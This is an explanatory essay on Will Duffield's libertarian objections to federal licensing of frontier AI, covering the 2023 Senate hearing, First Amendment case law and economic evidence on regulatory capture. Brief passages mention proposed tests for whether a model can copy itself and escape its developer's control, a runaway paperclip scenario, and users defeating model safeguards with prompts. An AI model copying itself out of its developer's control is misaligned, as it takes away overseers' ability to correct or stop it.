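# Will Duffield's case against federal licensing of AI

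## Altman's licensing proposal and Duffield's objections

Under AI licensing, a developer needs a government body's permission to build or release an AI model, and the body can later revoke it. Advocates mostly want licensing for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because they think some failures would be too harmful to leave to the courts afterwards. Critics answer that licensing slows useful products, protects established firms from competition and gives officials power over a technology that people use to write and draw. The idea reached a wide audience in the United States in May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed it to a Senate subcommittee. The dispute has since become practical, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described federal vetting of new models as a de facto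 licensing regime.

Will Duffield, one of the sceptics, studies speech and internet governance as an adjunct scholar at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, according to his Cato profile page, *Will Duffield*. He was a policy analyst there in 2022, when he published the paper and gave the interview that contain most of what he has said on the subject.

### The hearing of 16 May 2023

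The three witnesses before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law were Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who had become a critic of the industry. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked them what rules they would write, and Altman made three proposals. He would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reported, with the power to revoke licences. He wanted safety standards that tested for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape to computers outside its developer's control. He would also require experts independent of both the company and the agency to audit models against those standards.

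Altman also suggested two ways to set the threshold above which a developer would need a licence. The easier one was the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though he expected the figure to need revision as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capability, which is harder to apply but in his view more accurate. His examples were models that can manipulate people's beliefs or help to create new biological agents. Less capable models would fall under a different framework, so that start-ups, individual researchers and open-source developers could continue their work. A capability threshold suits a rule about releasing models better than a rule about building them, because nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists, whereas a regulator can measure computing power in advance.

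At the hearing, Senators Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker all supported a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury, which also noted calls for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, a hostile account from a libertarian magazine, reported that senators and witnesses cited the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as models. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, soon backed licensing too, comparing it to a driving licence, which requires proof of competence and can be lost for reckless driving. Altman later moved away from the idea. By the time he testified to the Senate again in 2025, the blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, described him as opposed to all meaningful regulation.

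Debate about the proposal often conflates several instruments that work differently. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, assess separately whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible. Under registration, a developer tells the government that a model exists and supplies certain facts about it, but need not wait for an answer. An audit is an examination against some standard, and a bad result carries no penalty unless another rule attaches one. Liability applies after harm, when a court decides who was at fault and makes that party pay. Only licensing requires developers to wait for permission. It therefore delays every applicant, including the many whose models would have hurt nobody, while liability costs fall mainly on those whose conduct or products end up in dispute. Liability works poorly,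 however, for harms too large for any defendant to pay for or too diffuse for any court to trace.

Many people who want AI regulated oppose licensing. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) called licensing impractical and anti-competitive, but asked for binding standards and a dedicated regulator to enforce them. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, feared that a licence would become a "superficial checkbox exercise" that left firms without real liability when their systems went wrong, according to the institute's *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*. Duffield's position is further from Altman's than either, because he would exempt toolmakers from that liability as well as from licensing.

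### Duffield on AI models as tools

Duffield appears to have published no commentary on Altman's proposal or on AI licensing as such. The best-known libertarian objection is that licensing would lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. The economist Bruce Yandle, not Duffield, made that argument about Altman in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*.

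Most of what Duffield has said about AI comes from a podcast interview with a Cato colleague, Chelsea Follett, published as Human Progress' *How AI Could Shape the Future*. The recording dates from about December 2022, judging by his references to ChatGPT as a development of the past few weeks, a robot-control model that Google had just announced, and a faked video of President Zelensky from "earlier this year". Altman testified about five months later, so Duffield was not responding to him. The objections below are to controls on AI tools in general, and how well they apply to a licensing regime has to be worked out case by case.

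Duffield first argued that regulation would come too early. He said that nobody, including the developer, learns what a tool is good for until the public has it. He gave the example of a young man with a cognitive difficulty who ran a lawn-mowing business and spent longer on business emails than on the lawns. The man started using ChatGPT to turn rough descriptions of what he wanted to write into professional emails. Misuse is just as hard to foresee. Duffield argued that society has to go through a disruptive period of learning either way, and should do so sooner because lessons from current tools will carry over to later ones.

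This argument is reasonable for a chatbot of 2022, whose mistakes were mostly small and visible. It holds only if early failures are survivable and resemble later ones, and advocates of licensing doubt both conditions for frontier models. If a model can help someone develop a new pathogen, the first failure may be a disaster, which is the reason for testing before release. Duffield also said that it was too early "at the moment", and that argument gets weaker with each generation of models unless someone supports it with new evidence.

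Duffield's second claim, about speech, is that generative AI, which produces text or images from a user's request, is an expressive technology and belongs with the others that Americans call the press. When the First Amendment was written, he said, the pen and the printing press were the only means of recording an idea and sending it beyond earshot, and courts have since extended its protection to newer ones. He said that taking such a tool away from people "would not just be wrong, but illegal". Altman also compared AI to the printing press at the hearing, speaking of a "printing press moment", but he supported oversight. Reason cited Elizabeth I as an awkward precedent for licensing, since she controlled printing through exclusive rights, which she assigned to a member of the printers' guild, partly in order to censor.

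How far the courts would follow Duffield depends on First Amendment doctrine, but his own wording is narrower than the slogan. He confined the point to "this generative AI space" and to tools "to the extent" that they are expressive, and he treated robotics and drug discovery as less strictly matters of speech. He also thought the harms within the speech category were smaller than people feared. He argued that a fake deceives people more through its context than through the image itself. The fake video of Zelensky telling his soldiers to lay down their arms failed, he said, because Ukrainians had seen the president in Kyiv days earlier urging them to fight on. One failed fake is thin evidence for a general rule, but the rule is plausible for well-known people and well-covered events. It is less reassuring for a private person whose acquaintances have no such context. According to a brief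 Cato Institute notice for another of his conversations, Duffield also said that many of the fears ChatGPT had inspired were unfounded.

Duffield spoke with the most feeling in the interview about access to AI. He hoped it would become an everyday go-between for people and systems they struggle with, such as county tax websites, payroll software and airline bookings. He warned against any rule that would "gate it away from the everyman" and leave it to vetted or powerful users, since that would widen existing gaps in wealth and power. He expected strict regulation to have this effect because a law against misuse would in practice restrict who may use a model rather than what it produces.

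Altman's proposal would license developers, and the public could still use a model that the agency had approved. Ordinary people would lose access only if the agency refused the model, delayed it, or attached conditions about who may use it. Duffield's worry is then about how the agency would behave, and about models that cannot satisfy the agency at all.

Open models are the clearest example of the latter, and Duffield's comments on them are the part of the interview closest to the licensing debate. In September 2022 Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, wrote to the White House about Stable Diffusion, an image generator that its makers had released for anyone to download. Duffield understood the letter to treat a model as unsafe if users can modify it and no platform controls it. He objected that by this standard "there's no real way to democratize AI", because every acceptable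 model would have to sit on a company's servers. Any revocable licence raises the same difficulty. Once thousands of people hold copies of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, revoking its licence has little effect. A strict regulator would therefore be tempted to refuse such models at the outset. Safety advocates see the same fact as the best reason for a check before release, since nobody can recall the model afterwards. The two sides disagree about whether it is worse to lose open models or to lose the ability to recall a model.

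Duffield also argued that closed AI is more likely to be military AI. When governments restrict a technology because it is dangerous, he said, the work moves into government and academia, and the state's purposes, "often quite bellicose", determine what gets built next. He gave nuclear energy as a cautionary example, though some at the hearing held up its regulator as a model. His argument is weaker when applied to Altman's plan, which would leave frontier development with commercial firms and their customers. It fits a policy of secrecy or export control better, and Duffield was speaking against proposals to treat generative AI like military technology. He considered strict regulation unlikely anyway, because legislators lacked the will. That forecast looked doubtful within half a year, when four senators were asking for an agency.

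Duffield's last claim is that the person who misuses a tool is responsible for the harm, not its maker. He pointed out that nobody requires printers to stop their owners from printing government secrets, and that VHS recorders went on sale although people could use them to copy tapes illegally. In his view, someone who retrains an open model to produce child sexual abuse imagery has committed a crime, and prosecutors should pursue it. He argued that controls "at essentially the printing press level" intervene in the wrong place.

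Duffield raised the hardest case for this rule. He said society is lucky that most people who choose terrorism are not very bright. He noted that the FBI sometimes gives a fake bomb to inept plotters who could not have built one, then arrests them. A friendly AI assistant might help the same people build a real bomb. He said the lack of moral constraints on such a system was concerning and that it was important to get this right. He still thought many cases of misuse would be worse in a world where only some people had the technology.

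The concession weakens the comparison with printers. A printer reproduces a document that its owner already has, while the assistant in Duffield's example supplies competence that the plotter lacked. The threat of prosecution is also a poor deterrent to someone who expects to die in the attack. Wide access may well be the better protection against fraud or in a dispute with a bureaucracy, where the intended victim can use an assistant too, but it does little to protect people near a bomb. The rule also doesn't cover harm that occurs without anyone misusing the tool. Duffield described that possibility in the same interview, through the familiar story of a powerful AI that follows an innocent order to make paperclips until it has consumed the earth, but his policy proposals deal only with people who misuse tools. If a model copies itself on to other computers, the example in Altman's safety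 tests, there may be no guilty user to prosecute.

### Why Duffield distrusts official discretion

Duffield's work on social media partly explains why he would rather accept these risks than a gatekeeper. *Jawboning against Speech* (Duffield, 2022) examines the informal pressure that American officials put on online platforms. Duffield defines jawboning as the use of official speech "to inappropriately compel private action". An official threatens to prosecute, regulate or legislate to obtain something they have no power to order. Officials can do this at will and without due process. The practice is older than the internet. President John F. Kennedy threatened steel producers with federal investigations and the loss of government contracts to stop a price rise.

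Duffield's main modern example is the Biden administration's campaign against vaccine misinformation in 2021. The president accused Facebook of "killing people", and his press secretary said about twelve people produced most of the anti-vaccine material on social media. When an interviewer then raised Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, the White House communications director said the administration was reviewing it. Duffield thought the claims about vaccines were almost certainly false but still constitutionally protected. The executive branch could not remove the posts itself, but Facebook could, and it had far more to lose from a change to Section 230 than from removing a dozen accounts. In a shorter article for the Cato Institute, he gave an earlier example from Congress, Senator Dianne Feinstein's 2017 warning to social media companies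 that they must deal with the misuse of their platforms, "or we will".

Two parts of this analysis also apply to AI, although Duffield does not make the connection himself. The first is about liability. After a 2018 law against sex trafficking exposed platforms to lawsuits over a range of prostitution-related speech, platforms took such speech down. A toolmaker who must pay for users' misuse has a similar motive to restrict everyone, and this is a better argument for holding users responsible instead than the analogy with printers.

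Duffield's other objection concerns leverage. He observed that an administration with antitrust cases to bring and subsidies to hand out always has some way to pressure companies, and that a company may comply without hearing an explicit threat. Courts, however, generally require an explicit threat before they will intervene. Requiring a licence to release frontier models would give officials unusually strong leverage, because an antitrust suit takes years and needs a judge, whereas an agency can hold up a product by failing to answer a letter. A developer waiting for approval would have good reason to listen when an official complained about what its chatbot said on vaccines or elections.

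A defender of licensing can reply that jawboning is objectionable because it happens outside the law, and that a statute could require published criteria, deadlines, written reasons and an appeal to a court. Duffield's own remedies include rules made by Congress, so he does not oppose using law to restrain officials. The agency's room to bargain would depend largely on the standards it applied. It would have little if it had to approve any model that stayed below a stated score on a test for biological weapons, and a great deal if it had to be satisfied that a model was "safe", the word Duffield objected to in Eshoo's letter.

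## Legal evidence on whether licensing a model licenses speech

An agency's room to bargain is also a constitutional question, because American courts are most suspicious of a licence when officials can refuse it for reasons of their own. Duffield did not apply his comparison with the press to licensing, but extended that far it would run as follows:

1. Generative models are expressive tools, like the printing press.
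2. The government may rarely demand permission before people express themselves.
3. A licence to build or release a model is therefore presumptively unconstitutional.

The argument is strong against a licence that depends on which ideas a model may convey, but much weaker against one that depends on the harm the model can help people do.

### What courts require of a licence to speak

A prior restraint is a government bar on speech before it is made, rather than a penalty afterwards. The Supreme Court applies a "heavy presumption" against such restraints, as Barthold (2026) notes in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom. The presumption is hardest to overcome when the government forbids a particular publication outright. In 1971 the government failed to stop the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing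 AI R&D*, take from that case the rule that publication must threaten direct, immediate and irreparable damage. They found one judge who thought the government had met that standard. In 1979 he barred The Progressive, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The case ended without a ruling on appeal after a newspaper printed similar material.

A licensing regime restrains speech less directly, since the speaker has to ask and may well receive permission. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) set the procedure for such schemes. Maryland made cinemas submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one without submitting it, and the state prosecuted him although it admitted that the board would have passed the film. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction but did not forbid film licensing as such. It held that a censor must decide within a short fixed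 period and, to stop a showing, must go to court and prove that the Constitution does not protect the film. The court must then rule promptly.

*City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988) concerned an Ohio city that gave its mayor discretion to grant or refuse annual permits for newspaper racks on public property, on any terms the mayor thought necessary and reasonable. The Plain Dealer, a Cleveland newspaper, sued without applying for a permit and won. The Court reasoned that a publisher who needs the mayor's goodwill every year may soften its coverage without being asked, and that a judge would struggle to detect the censorship. A frontier developer would likewise have to return to the licensing agency with each new model.

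The Court contrasted permits for the newspaper racks with building permits, which rarely work as a means of censorship. A licence that depended only on computing power would look more like a building permit, at least until the agency began reviewing the model's output.

These cases qualify the claim that government may rarely require permission for speech. It may do so if the standards are clear, decisions are quick and applicants can go to court. Mark and Scher think Congress could write an AI licence that meets these conditions. Both work for organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI and favour restrictions on release, but they advise lawmakers to assume that courts will give AI strong protection.

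Their account of administrative law suggests that an agency would find it hard to comply with *Lakewood*. They think the agency would need a clear grant of power from Congress, because courts now demand one for rules of major economic or political importance. Writing a significant rule can then involve up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment and up to 90 more days of review. A standard precise enough to satisfy *Lakewood* could be out of date by the time it took effect. Congress could shorten the process by statute, but the agency would still have to revise its tests often without appearing to invent them for each applicant.

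### Whether software counts as speech

The closest precedents for models come from the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it, which could include posting a program online. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that his source code, the form in which programmers write and read software, was speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed and held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they gave officials too much discretion and lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. The full court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

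*Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor's challenge to similar rules, set a more durable precedent. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

Mark and Scher apply these cases separately to each part of a model. They expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers use to train and run the model, since people write, read and discuss them. They expect no protection for the weights, the numbers that training produces, because people don't use them to communicate with each other. In their view, weights resemble object code, the machine-readable form of a program. They say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code, but the *Bernstein* panel expressly left that question open, so their conclusion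 about weights rests more on their own reasoning than on precedent. The obvious objection is that a ban on selling records would restrict music even though nobody can read a record's grooves.

They think outputs will be protected as the speech of the person using the model, who has something to convey even if the wording is a surprise. On this analysis, much depends on what the licence covers. A rule against publishing a training method would restrict something close to what Bernstein wanted to do, while a rule against releasing weights would affect speech mainly by preventing users from obtaining outputs.

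Courts have already approved one permission requirement for software that people use as a machine. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), which Mark and Scher cite, the Second Circuit upheld a registration requirement for the sellers of an automated trading program, who had told customers to follow its buy and sell signals mechanically. The same reasoning could apply to AI agents, since a command that a model sends to another computer doesn't inform a human reader.

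### How courts weigh the government's reasons

When a law restricts protected speech, whether a court upholds it usually depends on how closely the court examines its justification. A law that singles out speech for its subject or opinion faces strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest, and most such laws fail. A content-neutral law, such as a limit on loud music at night, faces intermediate scrutiny. It must serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden much more speech than that purpose requires.

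*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) shows that a security law can pass the milder test even when it threatens to close a major channel of communication. Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. It assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and it treated the law as content-neutral because one aim was to keep data on some 170 million American users from the Chinese government. The Court found that aim sufficient and did not rely on the government's other argument, that China might covertly manipulate what users saw. It stressed that its ruling was narrow.

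The decision helps defenders of AI licensing when they can point to a danger separate from any message, such as a model's ability to break into computers. It gives them little support if they object that a model persuades people of the wrong things. TikTok's owner also could have sold the app, which could then have carried the same videos as before, whereas a developer whose model fails a licensing test may be unable to offer it at all.

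### Chatbot output after *Garcia*

The best-known ruling on chatbot output came from a Florida trial court in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies after her teenage son killed himself. He had been talking to a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. She refused, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage", a qualification that Goldman (2025) emphasises in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. Courthouse News reported the order as a finding that language models are not speech, which goes beyond her wording. She criticised the company for comparing chatbots with protected media without explaining how they were alike. According to the Free Speech Center, she also let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's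 words.

*Garcia* therefore left open whether a model's output is speech. It was also a claim for damages after a death, so it did not involve a rule requiring advance permission. No higher court reviewed the order. A defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* points out, and the parties later settled.

The question has since come up in litigation over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack has argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI has also argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's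 Crimes*. A court that accepted this defence might not need to rule on the speech question.

Barthold thinks Judge Conway was plainly wrong to look for a human "expressive choice" behind each output. He relies first on the rights of readers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it refused to let a city punish a bookseller for an obscene book whose contents he might not have known, because fear of liability would lead booksellers to stock fewer books for everyone. *Smith* also lends some support to Duffield's wish to spare toolmakers from liability, but the Court objected only to holding sellers liable for what they didn't know.

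Barthold also argues that AI companies are editors. They choose training data and decide what a model will refuse to discuss, much as the organisers of a parade decide who may march. He accepts that the state may regulate an AI company's cybersecurity or energy use, but he regards any rule about what a chatbot says as a rule about speech. He thinks this holds even if the chatbot is called a product, because books are products too.

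The law professor Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. He argues that an output is nobody's speech. An AI system has no constitutional rights. Its developer is not communicating through it, because a general model is designed to be able to produce almost any statement, including ones the developer has never considered or would reject. GPT-4 can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, and Salib doubts that any engineer at OpenAI wanted to tell the world about it. A user who asks a question is not the author of the answer. A corporation's speech rights derive from those of its members, so if none of them is speaking, the corporation has no claim either.

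Salib argues that outputs still get some protection, under either of two theories. The first protects people's interest in hearing a speaker who has no speech rights of their own. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Supreme Court let the government override that interest, upholding the exclusion of a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. Under this theory, the government would need only a legitimate and genuine reason to restrict outputs. The second theory treats a model as a tool for producing speech, like a loudspeaker, and applies intermediate scrutiny.

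*Lamont* is a problem for the weaker of these tests, since the propaganda in that case came from abroad and the American reader won. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Sunstein (2024) calls the right to receive AI output an unanswered question. In other work he has treated *Kleindienst* as a ruling about immigration. Salib replies that immigration cannot explain the difference, because a foreign union organiser already living in the United States received strong protection in another immigration case. He also cites a decision upholding limits on press interviews with prisoners. However, judges usually defer to officials on prisons and borders, so neither *Kleindienst* nor the prison decision gives much reason to expect the same deference over what adults read at home.

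Salib's comparison with tools is more persuasive than Barthold's comparison with editors, and it fits the rootworm example better. The editorial argument is stronger when a company has decided how its model should handle a disputed political question. A court could reasonably protect that decision more than the many answers nobody planned.

### Two licence conditions compared

Suppose Congress created a licence for frontier models with two conditions. The first prohibits the model from producing misinformation. The second requires the developer to let an independent laboratory measure how much the model helps untrained people plan the production of listed pathogens, and requires the agency to approve any model whose help stays below a published level.

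The misinformation condition is hard to reconcile with nearly every rule above. "Misinformation" has no settled meaning, so the agency would decide case by case what counted, with the kind of discretion that made the permit scheme in *Lakewood* unconstitutional. The condition would cover politics, medicine and history, and officials would apply it according to their own beliefs. An advocate quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* warned that, if outputs had no protection, the government could make chatbots recognise only two genders. Another administration could use the same power to make them recognise more than two.

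A court that treated outputs as protected speech would apply strict scrutiny, and the government would probably lose. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours, and a plurality of the justices rejected the idea that false statements are unprotected. Mark and Scher find no precedent in which misinformation justified restricting speech.

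Salib's theory would give the government a better chance, since he thinks even-handed rules against false outputs could survive. But he tells lawmakers to regulate factual accuracy and leave opinion alone, and a bare ban on "misinformation" does not make that distinction. Congress could draft a narrower condition that covers only unlawful speech, such as false commercial advertising and libel. That would be easier to defend because, as Sunstein points out, such speech does not gain protection when it comes from an AI system.

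The pathogen test has a clearer standard. An applicant can know in advance what the laboratory will measure, and a judge can check whether the agency followed the result. The test still refers to content, because someone has to read the model's answers to score them, and Mark and Scher warn that a court might apply strict scrutiny for that reason. Salib would answer with *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on where adult cinemas could open because the city was concerned about crime nearby, not the films' ideas. The government's concern here is likewise a harm, deaths from disease, which it can try to prevent without suppressing opinions about pathogens.

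Even under strict scrutiny, the government would have a serious case. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups even peaceful training, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher rely on this to argue that preventing a future danger can be a compelling interest. The comparison is imperfect, because *Holder* concerned help given in coordination with known groups, while a developer who releases a model offers it to everyone, including vaccine researchers.

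Narrow drafting could be the harder problem. Salib explains that users often find prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, so regulators will want a margin of safety. They might penalise a model for giving instructions for tear gas or rat poison, as a sign that it could also be induced to explain VX, a nerve agent. Each such extension protects more people but makes the rule harder to defend as narrow. Mark and Scher add that training a model to pass a safety test can alter its answers on unrelated subjects. A developer could then argue that the test had changed lawful speech, although the government would reply that it had never asked for the change.

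Some opponents of licensing accept the distinction between these conditions, at least as a guide for companies. In *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression* (2024), Duffield's Cato colleague David Inserra criticises a Senate licensing plan and government efforts against misinformation. He says that firms should certainly stop their models from producing malware or instructions for bioweapons, but does not say that the government should make firms prove they have done so before release.

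Altman's proposed test for self-copying would be even easier to defend as a rule about conduct, because copying files conveys no idea. But the government would have difficulty showing evidence of harm. In 2025, Mark and Scher expected some judges to find the loss of control over an AI system too abstract to count as a compelling danger, while they expected the threat of biological weapons to fit existing precedent.

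## Economic evidence on capture, entry and innovation

A licence that survives a court challenge can still do economic harm if it protects the firms that already lead the market. Duffield worried that restricted access would concentrate power, and other critics have made the economic argument for that worry. Evidence from other industries supports them on one point, that approval requirements keep new firms out. It also suggests that testing before sale is most valuable for new and risky products, and some of it counts against Duffield's wish to spare toolmakers from liability.

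### How a licence can protect incumbents

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often want regulation because it keeps out competitors. Large AI developers would have influence over a licensing agency from the start, because they have the most capable models and employ many of the people who know how to test them. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, views licensing favourably but says the federal government lacks expertise in machine learning. Officials who rely on a company to explain a risk may come to see it as the company does, and some will hope to work there later.

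*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the best-known proposal for frontier licensing, illustrates the problem because staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft wrote it with academics and think-tank researchers, though it says that not every author endorsed all of it. The paper itself warns of capture, and its remedies include using independent experts, rotating officials between posts, and requiring a waiting period before a former regulator can join a regulated company. Company staff may have contributed in good faith, since few outsiders knew as much, but an agency would depend on the same people when it wrote its tests.

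*The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, from the free-market think tank R Street, argues that the risk of capture is highest when an agency regulates a single industry, because neither the agency nor the industry wants new developments to disrupt that industry. A firm that helped to design the tests would already have built its procedures around them. A newcomer with an unusual method might first have to persuade the agency that a test did not suit that method.

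Compliance costs protect incumbents even if nobody lobbies, because much of the required work does not shrink with the project. A hypothetical licence that required $5 million of testing, security reviews and legal advice would add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion project and 50% to the cost of a $10 million one. Delay also protects incumbents, because a company with other products can live on their revenue while it waits for a decision, whereas a start-up may have nothing else to sell.

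### Whether a high threshold exempts small developers

Safety advocates reply that the $10 million project would not need a licence. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an essay with the same title as the earlier paper, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) expected that frontier models would soon cost hundreds of millions of dollars in computing power, so the rules would apply only to a handful of rich companies. They accepted that the market for those models might still become more concentrated, so they proposed subsidising smaller developers and using antitrust law against dominant ones.

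This reply is convincing when the threshold is new, but becomes less so if the threshold stays fixed while computing gets cheaper. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report any model that used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, and a licensing law could use the same figure. Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, roughly what an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, offered in 2025. A training run at the threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million, before salaries and failed experiments. The hypothetical $5 million licence would add 3.6%. If the price of computing then halved three times, the same run would cost about $17 million and the licence would add 29%, so the law would apply to much smaller firms without being amended.

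Congress could raise the threshold as computing got cheaper, but Anderljung and colleagues point out that algorithms also improve, so the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year. A higher threshold could therefore exempt dangerous models. They suggest lowering the threshold over time by a formula, which would address that danger but subject small developers to licensing even sooner.

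They also see a loophole in which someone takes an open model from just below the threshold and trains it further. One possible answer is to set some conditions on releasing open models that used a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount of computing. On the figures above, a run at one hundredth of the threshold costs about $1.4 million, which many start-ups could afford. Such conditions could be much lighter than a licence, but they would no longer apply only to rich companies.

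Another of their options would help small developers more, because most of them work behind the frontier. Once testing had shown that a model was safe, the law could exempt any model that developers expected to perform worse. The exemption would grow as the agency learned more. But performance is hard to predict, because a better algorithm or dataset can make a cheap model surprisingly capable. Officials would have to judge which differences mattered, which would give them back some of the discretion that Duffield distrusts.

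### What AI companies have lobbied for

The argument about entry barriers implies that leading AI companies will seek strict rules. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, found experts more worried that companies would seek weak ones. They conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with specialists from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. The interviewer asked each specialist what companies wanted from AI policy, then showed them a list of ways an industry can influence government and asked which mattered most.

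Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting, such as telling policymakers that regulation would hand victory to China. Thirteen named direct advocacy, ten named influence over academics, and nine named control of information, such as withholding details of how a model was trained. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of regulation to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said that AI companies had not yet made enough commercial progress to bother, and the other said that a regulatory barrier hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer described a subtler version, in which a large company lobbies for a law requiring what it already does, so that only its competitors have to spend money.

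The study is small, and Wei and colleagues chose interviewees partly for convenience. The counts show how many experts thought a method important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. No one could have observed the capture of an AI licensing agency, because none existed. Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, and the researchers warn against treating their results as a forecast. The interviews are still useful evidence that companies usually wanted less regulation in early 2024. That weakens the claim that licensing is mainly an industry project, but it does not show that companies would leave an agency alone once Congress had created it.

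Altman's record fits both patterns. He asked for licensing in 2023. At a hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful a European-style system of prior approval would be, and Altman said it would be "disastrous".

A cynic can explain both positions by self-interest. In 2023 OpenAI was well ahead, and a licence would have burdened the companies trying to catch up. By 2025 it faced strong open-weight models from China, whose developers would not have needed an American licence to build them. Supporting regulation may also have carried little risk while Congress seemed unlikely to pass any. Wei and colleagues report that many companies support rules much more in public than in private.

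Altman may equally have changed his mind about the risks, or decided that falling behind China was the greater danger. He also faced a new administration hostile to AI regulation. His public statements don't show which explanation is right, but they are evidence against the theory that a leading firm always wants a licence. Even if a company proposes a rule out of self-interest, the rule may still be a good one.

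### Approval and entry in other industries

Medical devices, which American law divides into three classes, provide some of the best evidence on how approval affects entry. Makers of Class III devices, the riskiest, generally need clinical evidence and approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), at an average cost of $75 million according to a survey of mostly young firms. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show that a product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, at an average cost of $24 million. Most makers of Class I devices need only register.

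*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) studies what happened after the FDA moved whole types of medical device into a lower regulatory class. It compares the change in each reclassified type with the change over the same years in similar types that kept their class. A general boom in medical technology would affect both groups, so it should not distort the result.

In the 12 cases where the FDA moved a device type from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, patent filings and submissions of new devices rose by 140% to 315%. Entry by firms that had never submitted a device rose by 600%, although from a base of only one such firm per device type every ten years. Firms with the least experience of FDA procedures increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced. This strongly supports the argument about fixed costs, because familiarity with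 the regulator had been a competitive advantage and lost much of its value when approval became easier.

Rogers found no consistent change in serious injuries and deaths after these moves, but the preferred estimate suggested that hospitalisations rose.

Moves from Class II to Class I had smaller effects on innovation but better effects on safety. The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%, and the prices of medical procedures that used the devices fell by 32%. Hospitalisations linked to the devices fell by 61% to 71%. Rogers attributes the improvement in safety mainly to liability. FDA clearance had given manufacturers a partial defence against lawsuits, which they lost when their devices no longer needed clearance. Large firms, which had more assets at risk in a lawsuit, improved safety more than small ones. A 2015 reclassification of devices whose makers already lacked the defence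 produced no such improvement.

Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, raised a problem with the safety data in an earlier draft. The FDA's injury database began accepting reports from hospitals in 1991, distributors in 1993 and manufacturers in 1996. Many of the moves to Class I happened in the same decade, so changes in reporting could explain some of the apparent effect. The later version adds measures that adjust for reporting and for how often doctors used a device. Rogers reports similar results with these measures, though only 15 of the device types moved to Class I had suitable data on use.

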